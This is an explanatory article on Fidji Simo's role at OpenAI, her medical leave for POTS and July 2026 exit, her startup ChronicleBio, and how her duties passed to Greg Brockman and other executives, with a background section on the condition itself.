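# Fidji Simo's exit from OpenAI's number two job, July 2026

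## Fidji Simo and the job she held at OpenAI

On 9 July 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second-ranking executive, said she would give up her full-time job after three months of medical leave and become a part-time adviser, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began as a research lab. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. A nonprofit controls the company, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, a cofounder. *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) recounts that the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days, after investors backed him and many employees threatened to leave.

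By the spring of 2025, Altman was describing OpenAI as three "pillars": Research, which developed the AI models; Compute, which secured the chips and data centres the models ran on; and Applications, which held the product, business and operating teams. He created Applications that May for Simo to lead. Her title was CEO of Applications at first and CEO of AGI deployment by the time she left.

Five other executives matter to the story. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, is OpenAI's president, Sarah Friar is chief financial officer, and Jason Kwon is chief strategy officer. Brad Lightcap was chief operating officer until April 2026, when he moved to "special projects" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave*, 2026). Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace-messaging company Slack, was chief revenue officer.

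### From Facebook to OpenAI's board

Simo grew up in a small port city in southern France, in a family mostly of fishermen, and was the first of them to finish high school. She earned a master's degree in management at the HEC Paris business school and spent four years at eBay. In 2011 she joined Facebook to help lead advertising in its News Feed. Smith (2025) reports in *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family* that she became director of product development in 2014, worked on the company's mobile advertising, and became head of the whole Facebook app in 2019.

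She joined the board of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, in January 2021 and became its chief executive that August. Under her, Instacart went public in September 2023 and pushed hard to earn more from advertising. By May 2025 its shares had risen 52% since the listing, compared with 30% for the Nasdaq index, according to Kahn. When she came to OpenAI, she had built an advertising business inside a very large consumer product and taken a company public, neither of which OpenAI had done.

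Before taking the job, Simo served on OpenAI's board, which she joined in March 2024 as one of three new directors. Field notes in *Instacart’s CEO is about to take the reins of a big chunk* that Altman regained his own board seat at the same time, after an internal investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

### The appointment of May 2025

Altman told staff on 7 May 2025 that Simo would become CEO of Applications, and OpenAI (2025) published his memo the same day under the title *OpenAI Expands Leadership with Fidji Simo*. He wrote that he had planned to wait a few weeks but had to announce the news early because of a leak.

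Under the memo, Simo would run OpenAI's "existing business and operational teams", which were responsible for how its research reaches the public, and report directly to Altman. He wanted her to help the company's "traditional" functions grow. Kahn describes the new division as a merger of the group that built and marketed the products with the group that supported commercial operations.

Altman remained CEO of the whole company and said he would continue to oversee all three pillars, including Applications. Research, Compute and Safety Systems (the teams that test models and build safeguards for their release) still reported to him. He also promised to stay closely involved in key company decisions. The title "CEO of Applications" therefore slightly overstated Simo's authority, because Altman had reserved the right to step into her area and she had no such right in his.

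Altman's stated reason for creating the job was that each of OpenAI's efforts could be a large company by itself. *OpenAI Hires Instacart CEO Simo For Major Leadership Role*, by Lessin and Efrati, also cites two people who had spoken to Altman and said he had lost interest in running the entire company. Altman came close to confirming this at a dinner in August 2025, where he said that he could not run four companies, according to *The power shift inside OpenAI*, a newsletter published that month by the technology site The Verge. The four he counted were consumer technology, infrastructure, the research lab, and newer ventures such as robots and devices. Simo was to run the first, though Altman kept the consumer device he was developing with the designer Jony Ive.

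Field gives Simo's starting date at OpenAI as 18 August 2025. This is consistent with Altman's memo, in which he wrote that she would leave Instacart over "the next few months" and join OpenAI later in the year. *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, says she joined in May 2025, but that was when her appointment was announced. Anything OpenAI shipped in the summer of 2025 was therefore the work of other people, and much of what it shipped that autumn must have been under way before she started.

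### The size of the job

In Simo's first week, The Verge expected her to oversee Lightcap, Friar, the chief product officer Kevin Weil, the head of software engineering Srinivas Narayanan, and the leaders of marketing, policy, legal and human resources, though OpenAI had not yet settled the reporting lines. Later accounts support most of this list. *Fidji Simo*, her biography for the advertising festival Cannes Lions, describes her as overseeing product development, engineering, sales, finance, marketing, legal and "people" teams. Сизов confirms that Lightcap, Friar and Weil came to report to her.

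The team was awkward to inherit because Lightcap was close to Altman, and both Weil and Friar had been chief executives. The Verge expected Altman to have fewer direct reports than Simo: Brockman, the chief research officer Mark Chen, the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the hardware executive Peter Welinder and the head of safety Johannes Heidecke.

Heath (2026) interviewed Simo in February 2026 for *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* and found that she oversaw everything outside research and compute: ChatGPT, the Sora video app, the coding agent Codex, sales to businesses, and advertising.

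Estimates of the share of OpenAI's workforce that Simo led range from a third to two-thirds. Field wrote in July 2025, before Simo had started, that she would lead "at least one-third" of the company. A month later, The Verge reported that she would lead most of its roughly 3,000 employees. Business Insider put the share at nearly two-thirds in March 2026, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026). After Simo stepped down, Hinchliffe gave two figures in Fortune, "more than half" in July (*Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, 2026) and two-thirds in August (*OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, 2026).

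Fortune's two figures are consistent, since two-thirds is more than half. None of these writers gives a headcount for her division or explains how the share was calculated. Business Insider's figure deserves the most weight because it dates from the last weeks she was doing the job, and the August figure agrees with it. Field's "at least" figure was a minimum, given before the division had its final shape. It seems safe to say that well over half the company, and probably close to two-thirds, answered to Simo by the spring of 2026.

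It is harder to establish how free she was to run it, because the main source is Simo herself. She told Business Insider that OpenAI had given her a CEO's responsibilities so that she could run her part of the company autonomously. By her account, Altman deferred to her where he had no strong view, and they would "debate it out" where he did. Daring Fireball, a long-running technology blog, was unconvinced, arguing that companies with two CEOs seldom work unless the two are equals and that Simo did not look like Altman's equal. The appointment memo makes plain that she was not formally his equal, but in practice few executives anywhere have had a wider remit. *Open AI*, a Global Finance profile written around the time of her appointment, was already calling her the "unofficial number two".

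The commercial side of Simo's job was daunting. Business Insider described the task as making the products profitable while persuading staff who had joined a research organisation that selling things would not change its mission. Deutsche Bank had projected that OpenAI would lose $143 billion between 2024 and 2029. OpenAI called that number wrong, and a person familiar with its finances pointed to reports that it would spend $111 billion in cash by 2030. Simo was brisk. A former colleague at Meta, Facebook's parent company, remembered that after a contentious meeting she sent the team a one-line message saying she was unlikely to change her mind and they should not spend time trying to persuade her.

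### From Applications to AGI deployment

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a report that OpenAI was renaming Simo's product organisation "AGI Deployment", among changes Altman announced to staff on 24 March 2026. Her own title changed afterwards. Business Insider still called her CEO of applications in the profile that Daring Fireball quoted on 31 March, and within days Field used the new title in *OpenAI’s AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*.

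Reuters reported that her title changed because OpenAI's executives were concentrating on research, including robotics and AGI, and wanted to combine more of the company's abilities in a single "super-app". In the new title, "deployment" means putting AI into people's hands. The research organisation remained responsible for developing AGI.

It is less clear whether her duties also changed, but the evidence suggests they did not. Six weeks before the renaming, Heath described her as responsible for everything outside research and compute, which left little on the commercial side for her to gain. Hinchliffe wrote in August that Simo led "commercial applications and later nearly the entire business side", which suggests that the job grew, but if so, most of that growth had happened by February. The grander title also gave her no control over safety. In the same announcement, Altman handed his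 direct oversight of the safety and security teams to Chen and Brockman.

### What she decided, and what happened on her watch

Altman was involved in every pillar, and OpenAI had started many of its 2025 and 2026 products before Simo arrived. Her responsibility is clearest where she signed the announcement herself.

Advertising in ChatGPT is the best-documented case. On 16 January 2026 Simo published OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) under her own name. The company would begin testing advertisements within weeks, for logged-in American adults on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would stay free of advertising. She wrote that advertisements would be labelled, would appear below ChatGPT's answers and would not influence them. OpenAI would not sell users' data to advertisers or show them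 users' conversations, and users could turn personalisation off.

The idea of putting ads in ChatGPT predated Simo's arrival. In August 2025, The Verge was already expecting them and listed her advertising experience among the reasons she suited the job. The plan was then delayed. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* places the announcement after a "code red" of 2 December 2025, an internal order to put improvements to ChatGPT first. Simo can fairly be credited with the form the advertising took and the public case for it. She told Heath that the model would have no information that an ad was on the screen unless the user asked about it, and would then give a neutral opinion, even an unflattering one. She also predicted that advertising would "probably forever" supply only a minority of OpenAI's revenue.

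OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, put the advertising business's annualised revenue at $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Friar said in early December that the rate had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November. An annualised rate projects revenue from a short recent period over twelve months, so a figure taken from a shopping peak makes the business look stronger than it is. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether the pace can last. Simo's prediction has held up so far. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in late August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), so advertising made up roughly 2.5% of it at that point.

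ChatGPT's advertisements sold quickly, but that does not prove they work for advertisers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they saw no results from them. Outsiders also cannot check Simo's promise that advertisers have no influence on the answers, because they cannot inspect how OpenAI trains its models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* makes this point and adds that advertisers will want to be part of the conversation itself, a possibility Simo had raised in her own post. The promise may well be true, but for now users have to trust the company. Most of the growth came after April, when Simo was on leave and others were running the business she had launched.

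OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, a shopping feature that was a second attempt to earn money from ChatGPT, in March 2026 after users largely ignored it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*. The feature fell within Simo's organisation, but that alone does not show that she personally decided to launch it or scale it back.

Health was closer to her own interests. In a memo before she started, she told staff that she was most excited about AI's potential for breakthroughs in health care. Within eight months of her arrival, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a more secure setting for sensitive medical questions. Hinchliffe credits Simo with guiding the project and plausibly guesses that her chronic illness made it a priority. In Simo's first week, Ashley Alexander, a product leader at Instagram, announced that she was joining OpenAI as vice president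 of product for health.

Simo also worked on protecting users, though this is often not obvious from her commercial titles. *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025) reports that one of her first two initiatives was a programme to certify workers' AI skills and the other concerned mental health. An audit published that October found signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent in hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users every week. Simo oversaw the launch of parental controls for teenagers' accounts and said that OpenAI was working on a way to predict users' ages. Under the advertising rules she signed in January, OpenAI would show no advertisements during the test to anyone who gave an age under 18 or whom its systems judged to be under 18, and none beside conversations about health, mental health or politics.

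Simo acknowledged that new features brought new kinds of behaviour every week, and that with 800 million people using ChatGPT weekly, the company could only catch as much as possible and keep refining its models. The research and safety teams, which reported to Altman at the time, did that refining. The protections most clearly attributable to Simo are therefore the parental controls and the limits on advertising. She was at most jointly responsible for how ChatGPT responded to people in distress.

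ChatGPT grew more slowly towards the end of 2025 and missed internal revenue targets, Сизов writes, and OpenAI turned towards coding tools, where its rival Anthropic was ahead. Simo explained the shift in a post on X in March 2026, arguing that when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had, a company should "double down" on it and avoid distractions. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, quotes the post and reports that she confirmed the next project, a desktop "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the web browser Atlas.

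Hinchliffe lists prioritizing the superapp among Simo's decisions. Daring Fireball criticized the decision as typical of someone who had run the Facebook app. It argued that people put up with a worsening Facebook because their friends are on it, while a ChatGPT user who dislikes the product can switch to a competitor. OpenAI unveiled the superapp on 9 July, the day Simo announced her exit. By then she had been away for three months and Brockman had formally taken over product strategy, although OpenAI said she had worked on the restructuring, according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an agentic future*. Simo largely chose the direction, but the finished product owes at least as much to the people who built it in her absence.

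The end of Sora fits her message, but that alone does not show that she was responsible for it. OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025, weeks after Simo started. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%. On 24 March OpenAI said that it would close the app, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gives the computing power it required as a main reason. As a result, a licensing agreement with Disney for more than 200 of its characters collapsed, along with a planned $1 billion investment, before any money had changed hands. The Sora research team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

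Altman told the staff about the Sora decision in the same message in which he handed over responsibility for safety and announced progress on a new model, codenamed Spud, The Information reported. Employees had complained that Sora drained computing resources, and OpenAI wanted the capacity for Spud and other priorities. Sora was Simo's product, but Altman was responsible for dividing computing power between products and research. Simo and Altman most likely made the decision together, but the published accounts do not establish which of them pushed for it.

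In remarks quoted by eWeek, Altman has since told TIME magazine that during this period the company made missteps in product direction and fell behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Simo was mainly responsible for product direction during her months in the job, but she never oversaw pretraining.

The oddest deal of Simo's time in the job was OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a technology news show, which is hard to reconcile with her advice to avoid distractions. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight*, lists the purchase among the things Simo had shepherded. Hinchliffe wrote this on 6 April 2026, three days after Simo told staff she was going on medical leave.

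## The illness, the medical leave and the decision to step down

Simo stepped away from her job because of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic disorder in which the heart rate rises abnormally on standing. She disclosed the diagnosis in a 2025 LinkedIn post, according to Reuters, and has talked about it openly since. But in her April 2026 memo she called it only "my neuroimmune condition", and in her July statement she did not name it, as TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness* notes.

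### What happens in POTS

When a person stands up, gravity pulls half a litre or more of blood into the legs and abdomen, so less blood returns to the heart. Without a correction, blood pressure would drop and the brain would get too little blood. Pressure sensors in the large arteries of the neck and chest detect the change almost immediately. The autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, digestion and other involuntary functions, then tightens the blood vessels and speeds up the heart. In a healthy adult, the heart rate settles about 10 to 20 beats a minute above its resting level, and blood pressure hardly changes.

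In someone with POTS, the heart speeds up far more than that, while blood pressure mostly holds steady. Standing brings on dizziness, palpitations, shakiness and trouble thinking clearly, and lying down relieves them. Many patients are also exhausted much of the time. POTS can have several causes, sometimes more than one in the same patient. In some patients, the nerves that control blood vessels in the legs work poorly, so blood pools in the legs. Others have too little blood in circulation, or release too much noradrenaline, a chemical the nervous system uses to speed up the heart.

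Vernino and colleagues (2021) set out the usual diagnostic criteria in *Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS)*, the report of an expert meeting that the US National Institutes of Health convened. An adult's heart rate must rise by at least 30 beats a minute within ten minutes of standing, and stay up. The threshold is 40 for patients aged 12 to 19, because teenagers' hearts normally speed up more. Symptoms must have lasted at least three months. Blood pressure must not fall and stay down by 20 points or more in the upper (systolic) figure, or by 10 or more in the lower. Doctors also have to rule out other explanations, such as dehydration, anaemia, an overactive thyroid or a drug's side effects.

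Suppose a 30-year-old woman has a heart rate of 70 and a blood pressure of 118/76 lying down. Her heart rate is 106 after three minutes of standing and 112 after ten, and her blood pressure is 114/78. Her heart rate has risen by 36 and then 42 beats per minute, while her systolic pressure has fallen by only 4 points. If she has had symptoms for months and nothing else explains them, she has POTS. If her systolic pressure had dropped to 92 instead, a fall of 26 points, the diagnosis would be orthostatic hypotension, because a racing heart is a normal response to low blood pressure. A man whose heart rate goes from 95 to 120 does not meet the criterion, even though his pulse ends up faster than hers, because it rose by only 25 beats.

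An estimated 0.2% to 1% of people have POTS, most of them women and most under 50. In the United States, that would be about 700,000 to 3.4 million people, too many for POTS to count as rare under American law, which sets the limit at fewer than 200,000. Some researchers have found smaller hearts in POTS patients, but a small heart is not part of the definition. Reuters's description of POTS as a rare condition in which the heart shrinks is therefore misleading on both counts.

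No treatment cures POTS. Doctors usually start with extra salt and fluids to increase blood volume, compression garments to keep blood from pooling in the legs, and exercise that patients can do sitting or lying down, such as rowing or recumbent cycling. If that is not enough, they may add propranolol or ivabradine to slow the heart, midodrine to tighten blood vessels, or fludrocortisone to help the body hold on to salt and water. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved any drug specifically for POTS, so doctors prescribe these drugs off label, based on small trials and experience with other conditions.

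### Whether POTS is an immune disease

Simo calls her condition "neuroimmune", which implies that the immune system is involved. In July, Hinchliffe listed POTS among autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, but the evidence does not establish that POTS is one.

There are decent reasons to suspect that the immune system is involved in POTS. The condition often begins after an infection, such as COVID-19, and patients have autoimmune diseases more often than chance would predict. Some researchers also thought they had found the cause in antibodies that bind to the receptors through which the nervous system controls the heart and blood vessels. *Postural Orthostatic Tachycardia Syndrome Is Associated With Elevated G-Protein Coupled Receptor Autoantibodies* (Gunning et al., 2019) reported raised levels of one such antibody in 89% of 55 patients.

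*Detection of G Protein-Coupled Receptor Autoantibodies in Postural Orthostatic Tachycardia Syndrome Using Standard Methodology* (Hall and colleagues, 2022) later cast doubt on that finding. It used the same kind of commercial test on 116 patients and 81 healthy people. Nearly everyone in both groups scored above the manufacturer's threshold, and the patients' levels were no higher than the healthy people's, so the test cannot tell doctors who is ill. The antibodies may still behave differently in patients, or a better test might find a difference.

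Treatment trials have not supported an immune cause for POTS either. Vernino and colleagues (2024) gave 30 POTS patients with signs of autoimmunity either pooled antibodies from donors, a standard treatment for several autoimmune diseases, or a comparison infusion of albumin, a blood protein. Symptoms improved no more with the antibodies than with albumin. The same year, the drugmaker argenx reported that efgartigimod, which lowers antibody levels in the blood, worked no better than a placebo in people whose POTS followed COVID-19. Both trials were small, and neither rules out an immune cause in some patients.

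An immune cause is a reasonable hypothesis, probably for a subset of patients, but nobody has established it for POTS as a whole. Simo's view is closer to this than her choice of word suggests. In August she told Fortune that the immune system might drive the disease in some patients and the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, in others.

### Seven years of working through it

Simo was diagnosed in 2019, according to Quartz (2026). She took over the Facebook app that year. About two years after she fell ill, Facebook offered her a full year of medical leave, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, urged her to "play the long game". She immediately declined. By her account, this happened around 2021, the year she left for Instacart.

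She was open about the illness in the years that followed. In 2021 she launched the Metrodora Institute to bring together the different kinds of care that patients with neuroimmune disorders need. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, reports that it closed shortly before Simo joined OpenAI, though its nonprofit arm survives as the Complex Disorders Alliance. Сизов is therefore wrong to write that she first spoke about her health problems in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* made a similar mistake, or at least left room for one, and later added a note that she had been open about the diagnosis since before OpenAI hired her.

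She relapsed a few weeks before starting at OpenAI in August 2025 and told her new colleagues when she arrived. By her account, she put off medical tests and new therapies throughout her time in the job to avoid missing a day. She took time off for the first time in March 2026, for tests. If that is right, she had worked for about seven months without a sick day while her condition fluctuated.

### The memo of 3 April

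Simo announced two personnel changes and then her own leave in a memo to her organisation on 3 April 2026. The Information reported the memo first, and Field published the full text. Simo wrote that the previous month had been "particularly rough health-wise", that she had pushed "a little too far", and that she needed to try new treatments to stabilise her health. She expected to be away "for the next several weeks".

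That rough month was also one of the busiest of her time at OpenAI. It included the public case for the superapp and the decision to close Sora, and she announced the purchase of TBPN to staff the day before the memo. She called the timing "maddening" because she would miss work she was excited about. Everything in the memo points to a temporary absence. She named colleagues to cover for her, including Brockman on product. She also said that Dresser would take on a larger job and report directly to her, which would be odd if she were planning to leave.

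OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann told The Verge that the company had a strong leadership team and was well placed to keep going.

Simo kept posting about her illness over the following days. She wrote on X that if any good came of having her health "exposed to the world", it would be more attention to POTS and related conditions. She added that even with all her resources and a great deal of support, she had been unable to avoid a medical leave.

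### From an expected return to the July statement

Six weeks later, on 15 May, OpenAI made Brockman's temporary control of product strategy official. It told Wired that day that Simo was still on leave and that it expected her back, according to Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026), which quotes the magazine. The Decoder also took the statement from Wired, so its report is not independent confirmation.

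Brockman's confirmation was slightly at odds with the expectation that Simo would return, but it does not show that OpenAI knew she would not. The company could have wanted both a settled product leader and Simo back in some form. Neither Simo nor OpenAI has said when during the leave she changed her mind, and she was still due to return according to the last public statement before her exit.

On Thursday 9 July, fourteen weeks after the memo, Simo told staff in a note that her recovery was taking longer than she had expected and that she would become a part-time adviser. The Wall Street Journal broke the news. Сизов writes that she posted the note on X soon after the Journal's story began to spread, and that Altman replied there.

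In a long, personal post on X, Simo wrote that a "severe exacerbation" of her illness had forced her to take leave. During those three months, she wrote, it had become clear that recovery would be "much longer and more complex" than she had thought and would need her full attention. Giving up the job was harder because it had felt like the one her whole career had been leading to.

Much of the rest was about her regret at not having stopped sooner. She wrote that people had called her courageous for putting her health first, but that she was making this decision only because she had failed to make it many times before. Doctors, friends and colleagues had been telling her for years to slow down. She described the leave she had refused at Facebook, adding "I wish I had listened." She traced the refusal to her upbringing in the port of Sète, where she grew up believing that opportunities should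 be seized with both hands because they were rare.

She also argued that some of AI's most important uses would be in people's daily lives, in their health, finances and time. She described how jarring it was to help build the future while living with a disease that has no cure. Simo thanked Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's board for "offering a way" to keep contributing without putting her recovery at risk. This suggests that the company proposed the advisory role, though she may have asked for it.

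Altman replied that he was "really sad about this" and grateful for her work and friendship, and he wished her a speedy recovery. His post, which Quartz quotes in full, ended with "this sucks". OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* reports that the company said Simo had worked with Brockman on the transition, but OpenAI said something so similar about the May reorganisation that this may be the same statement. Simo gave no reason other than her health, and The Next Web saw no sign of a dispute.

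### What the adviser does

Little is public about Simo's new role, and most of it comes from her first interview after stepping down, which Fortune published on 3 August. In *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS*, Forlini (2026) reports that Simo was still in the leadership team's Slack channel and regularly spoke there with Altman and Brockman. She was mainly occupied with her recovery and what Forlini calls a never-ending schedule of medical appointments. Simo described herself as "physically the worst I've ever been".

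Being in that channel lets her follow the leadership's discussions and give her opinion before a decision is made, which many outside advisers cannot do. However, she has no known authority to make decisions, and nobody is known to report to her. OpenAI and Simo have not disclosed her hours, her pay, the length of the arrangement, the subjects she advises on, or what happened to any OpenAI shares she held or was due to receive.

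Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) still described her as an adviser on 14 August. There appears to have been no announcement about her role since then.

### ChronicleBio

Simo's other project is ChronicleBio, a startup that collects blood from people with poorly understood chronic illnesses and looks for biological differences among them. It studies POTS, long COVID and ME/CFS, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome. The Next Web's *She left OpenAI’s number two job* dates its launch to August 2025, the month she started as CEO of Applications, so she did not leave OpenAI to found it. Her cofounders are Rohit Gupta, the chief executive, and Rishi Reddy, the executive chairman. Gupta used to run centres at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, that store biological samples for research.

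In its first year ChronicleBio drew blood 890 times from 709 patients in Utah, Arizona, Texas and India. By August it had more than 3,500 tubes in storage and had raised $15 million. It had also extracted 153 terabytes of data from the blood, which Forlini compares with 45 terabytes for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. That comparison makes the dataset sound more useful than it is, because detailed biological measurements produce enormous files, about 216 gigabytes per patient here, and the number of patients is what limits a search for subgroups. The number of repeat visits matters too, because Simo wants to see how the disease changes over time and how patients respond to drugs. These totals mean that at least 528 of the patients, about three-quarters, had given blood only once.

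All of these patients came from clinics, so people too ill to travel were probably missing. To reach them, ChronicleBio planned to open sign-ups on 11 August for blood collection at home anywhere in the United States. The test would be free for the first 250 participants and $400 for later ones, which Simo said was the company's cost. Participants would receive a report on their results, and ChronicleBio would keep the data, which it analyses with models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

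Simo argues that drug trials for these conditions often fail because they mix different diseases. Doctors diagnose POTS by a symptom, a racing heart, which can have several biological causes. A drug that fixes one of those causes won't help most of the patients in an ordinary trial, and the company running the trial may conclude that the drug does not work. John Mumm, ChronicleBio's chief scientific officer, who previously worked on cancer and autoimmune disease, said in a company press release that the right biological marker can raise a drug's response rate from 20% to 70%.

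If POTS is several diseases, a trial that mixes them could miss a drug that works well for one. Suppose there are five equally common sub-diseases, and a drug helps 70% of patients with one of them. Everyone else improves at the placebo rate, say 15%. In a mixed group, 26% of patients on the drug would get better (a fifth of 70 plus four-fifths of 15), compared with 15% on placebo. Researchers would need about 415 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that 11-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With only 100, they would miss it almost three times out of four. If they enrolled only patients with the right sub-disease, the difference would be 55 points and they would need around 20 patients, although they would have to screen about 100 to find them.

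All of this depends on having a test that sorts patients correctly before the trial begins. Looking for subgroups afterwards is much less reliable, because a useless drug will seem to help some patients. If researchers check five subgroups, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, they have a 23% chance of at least one apparent success by luck. Simo gave Forlini the example of a long COVID trial that stopped because the drug had not helped the group as a whole, although some participants were doing well on it. Those participants may have belonged to a subgroup that the drug helped, but some patients also improve on a placebo. Only a new trial in similar patients could show whether the drug was responsible.

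Simo said ChronicleBio had already found five sub-diseases with distinct biology behind the same symptoms. She did not say in the interview how the company had separated them, or whether the same five had appeared in a second set of patients. She said the company would start testing existing drugs on its patients before the end of 2026, and then look for biotech and pharmaceutical partners to develop new ones.

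## How her duties passed to Greg Brockman and others

OpenAI divided Simo's job among Brockman and others in three steps over fourteen weeks. Brockman took over product temporarily on 3 April and permanently on 15 May, and on 9 July Simo announced that the head of sales would also report to him.

### April: cover for a medical leave

Simo first divided her duties in the memo that announced her leave. Brockman would run the product organisation from April while she was away, in addition to leading the building of OpenAI's data centres, which he already did. Fortune (2025) had called him the company's "builder-in-chief" the previous November and described him arranging deals for computing power.

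Axios reported that Kwon, Friar and Dresser would split oversight of business and operations. Kwon's strategy organisation took over OpenAI's government work and OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with national governments. Friar kept finance. Dresser remained chief revenue officer and took over most of the work of Lightcap, who stepped down as chief operating officer.

Lightcap stopped running day-to-day operations and moved to special projects, reporting directly to Altman. One of his main tasks, Bloomberg reported, was a joint venture with private equity firms that would sell OpenAI's software to businesses. The venture was reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment. Private equity firms own many companies, and Axios notes that AI labs court them in the hope that those companies will come to depend on their models and become large customers.

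Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, was stepping down at the same time to recover from cancer. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief at Meta, filled in for her and was to recruit a permanent successor.

Dresser, the head of sales, was now also doing most of a chief operating officer's job, but formally reported to Simo, who was away. Published accounts do not establish who supervised Dresser in practice. Altman is the likeliest candidate, since he had kept overall responsibility for Applications when he created it.

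### May: one product organisation

On Friday 15 May OpenAI told staff that Brockman would lead product strategy in addition to his infrastructure work. He combined the teams behind ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. In a memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, he wrote that the company would invest in a "single agentic platform". An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, as Codex does when it writes and tests a program. Brockman's stated aim was to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale".

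AIChief, an AI news site, describes four groups under him:

- Thibault Sottiaux, who had led engineering for Codex, took core product and platform.
- Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, took "critical enterprise industries".
- Ashley Alexander, who had been in charge of health products, took consumer products, including health, commerce and personal finance.
- Vijaye Raji, the chief technology officer of Applications, took core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth.

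Raji's "core infrastructure" presumably meant the software systems that the products run on, since Brockman kept the data centres. Raji also took over the advertising business that Simo launched in January.

The new assignments reflected OpenAI's priorities. Sottiaux, who came from Codex, took over ChatGPT, while his counterpart from ChatGPT moved to work on business customers. A June profile of Sottiaux, *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* (2026), confirms that he oversaw both Codex and ChatGPT and reported directly to Brockman. By then, OpenAI had closed Sora and a platform for scientists to make room for the superapp.

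Brockman had defended the change of direction in a podcast interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, after OpenAI shut down video generation. The host, Kantrowitz, said OpenAI seemed to be winning with consumers but had turned to business anyway. Brockman first replied that OpenAI had been developing deep learning to find out whether it could have the positive impact the company had always pictured. He also expected much better models within the year. Together with the memo, his answer suggests a technical argument for the merger: once models can carry out whole tasks, a chatbot and a coding agent become similar products, and separate teams would duplicate each other's work.

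It is less clear how final the May change was for Simo. A month after OpenAI made Brockman's role official, the June profile still described him as responsible for the product teams while she was on medical leave. Her title had not changed, and OpenAI had announced nothing new about sales or finance. If she had returned that summer, she would still have been a senior executive with a large business organisation, but Brockman would have set the strategy for the products she was hired to run.

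### July: the remaining duties

Simo wrote in a note on 9 July that her responsibilities would go to Brockman, Friar and Kwon, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the note. InternetUA's *Друга генеральна директорка OpenAI йде з компанії* (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, gives the same three names and adds that Dresser would report directly to Brockman. Neither article explains which duties Friar and Kwon received beyond those they already had.

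Brockman already oversaw the teams that built OpenAI's products and the data centres that ran them, so the main change that day was that the executive in charge of sales now reported to him too. PYMNTS cites a 10 July CNBC report, based on unnamed sources, that described him as the new second-in-command and said OpenAI did not plan to hire a replacement for Simo.

The table shows who ran each function. "Unknown" means no reliable account names the person. The last column gives the position in December 2026 and, if the latest evidence is older than that, the date of the evidence.

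| Function | March 2026 | April | Late July | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Simo | Brockman, interim | Brockman, with Sottiaux over ChatGPT and Alexander over health, commerce and personal finance | Brockman and Sottiaux (August); Alexander's position unknown |
| Enterprise product | Simo | Brockman, interim | Brockman, with Sottiaux over Codex and Turley over enterprise industries | Brockman and Sottiaux (August); Turley's position unknown |
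| Sales | Dresser, in Simo's organisation | Dresser, formally under Simo | Dresser, under Brockman | Dali Rajic, apparently under Brockman (August) |
| Finance | Friar, under Simo | Friar; reporting line unknown | Friar; reporting line unknown | Friar; reporting line unknown |
| Marketing | Rouch, in Simo's organisation | Briggs, interim | Unknown | Unknown |
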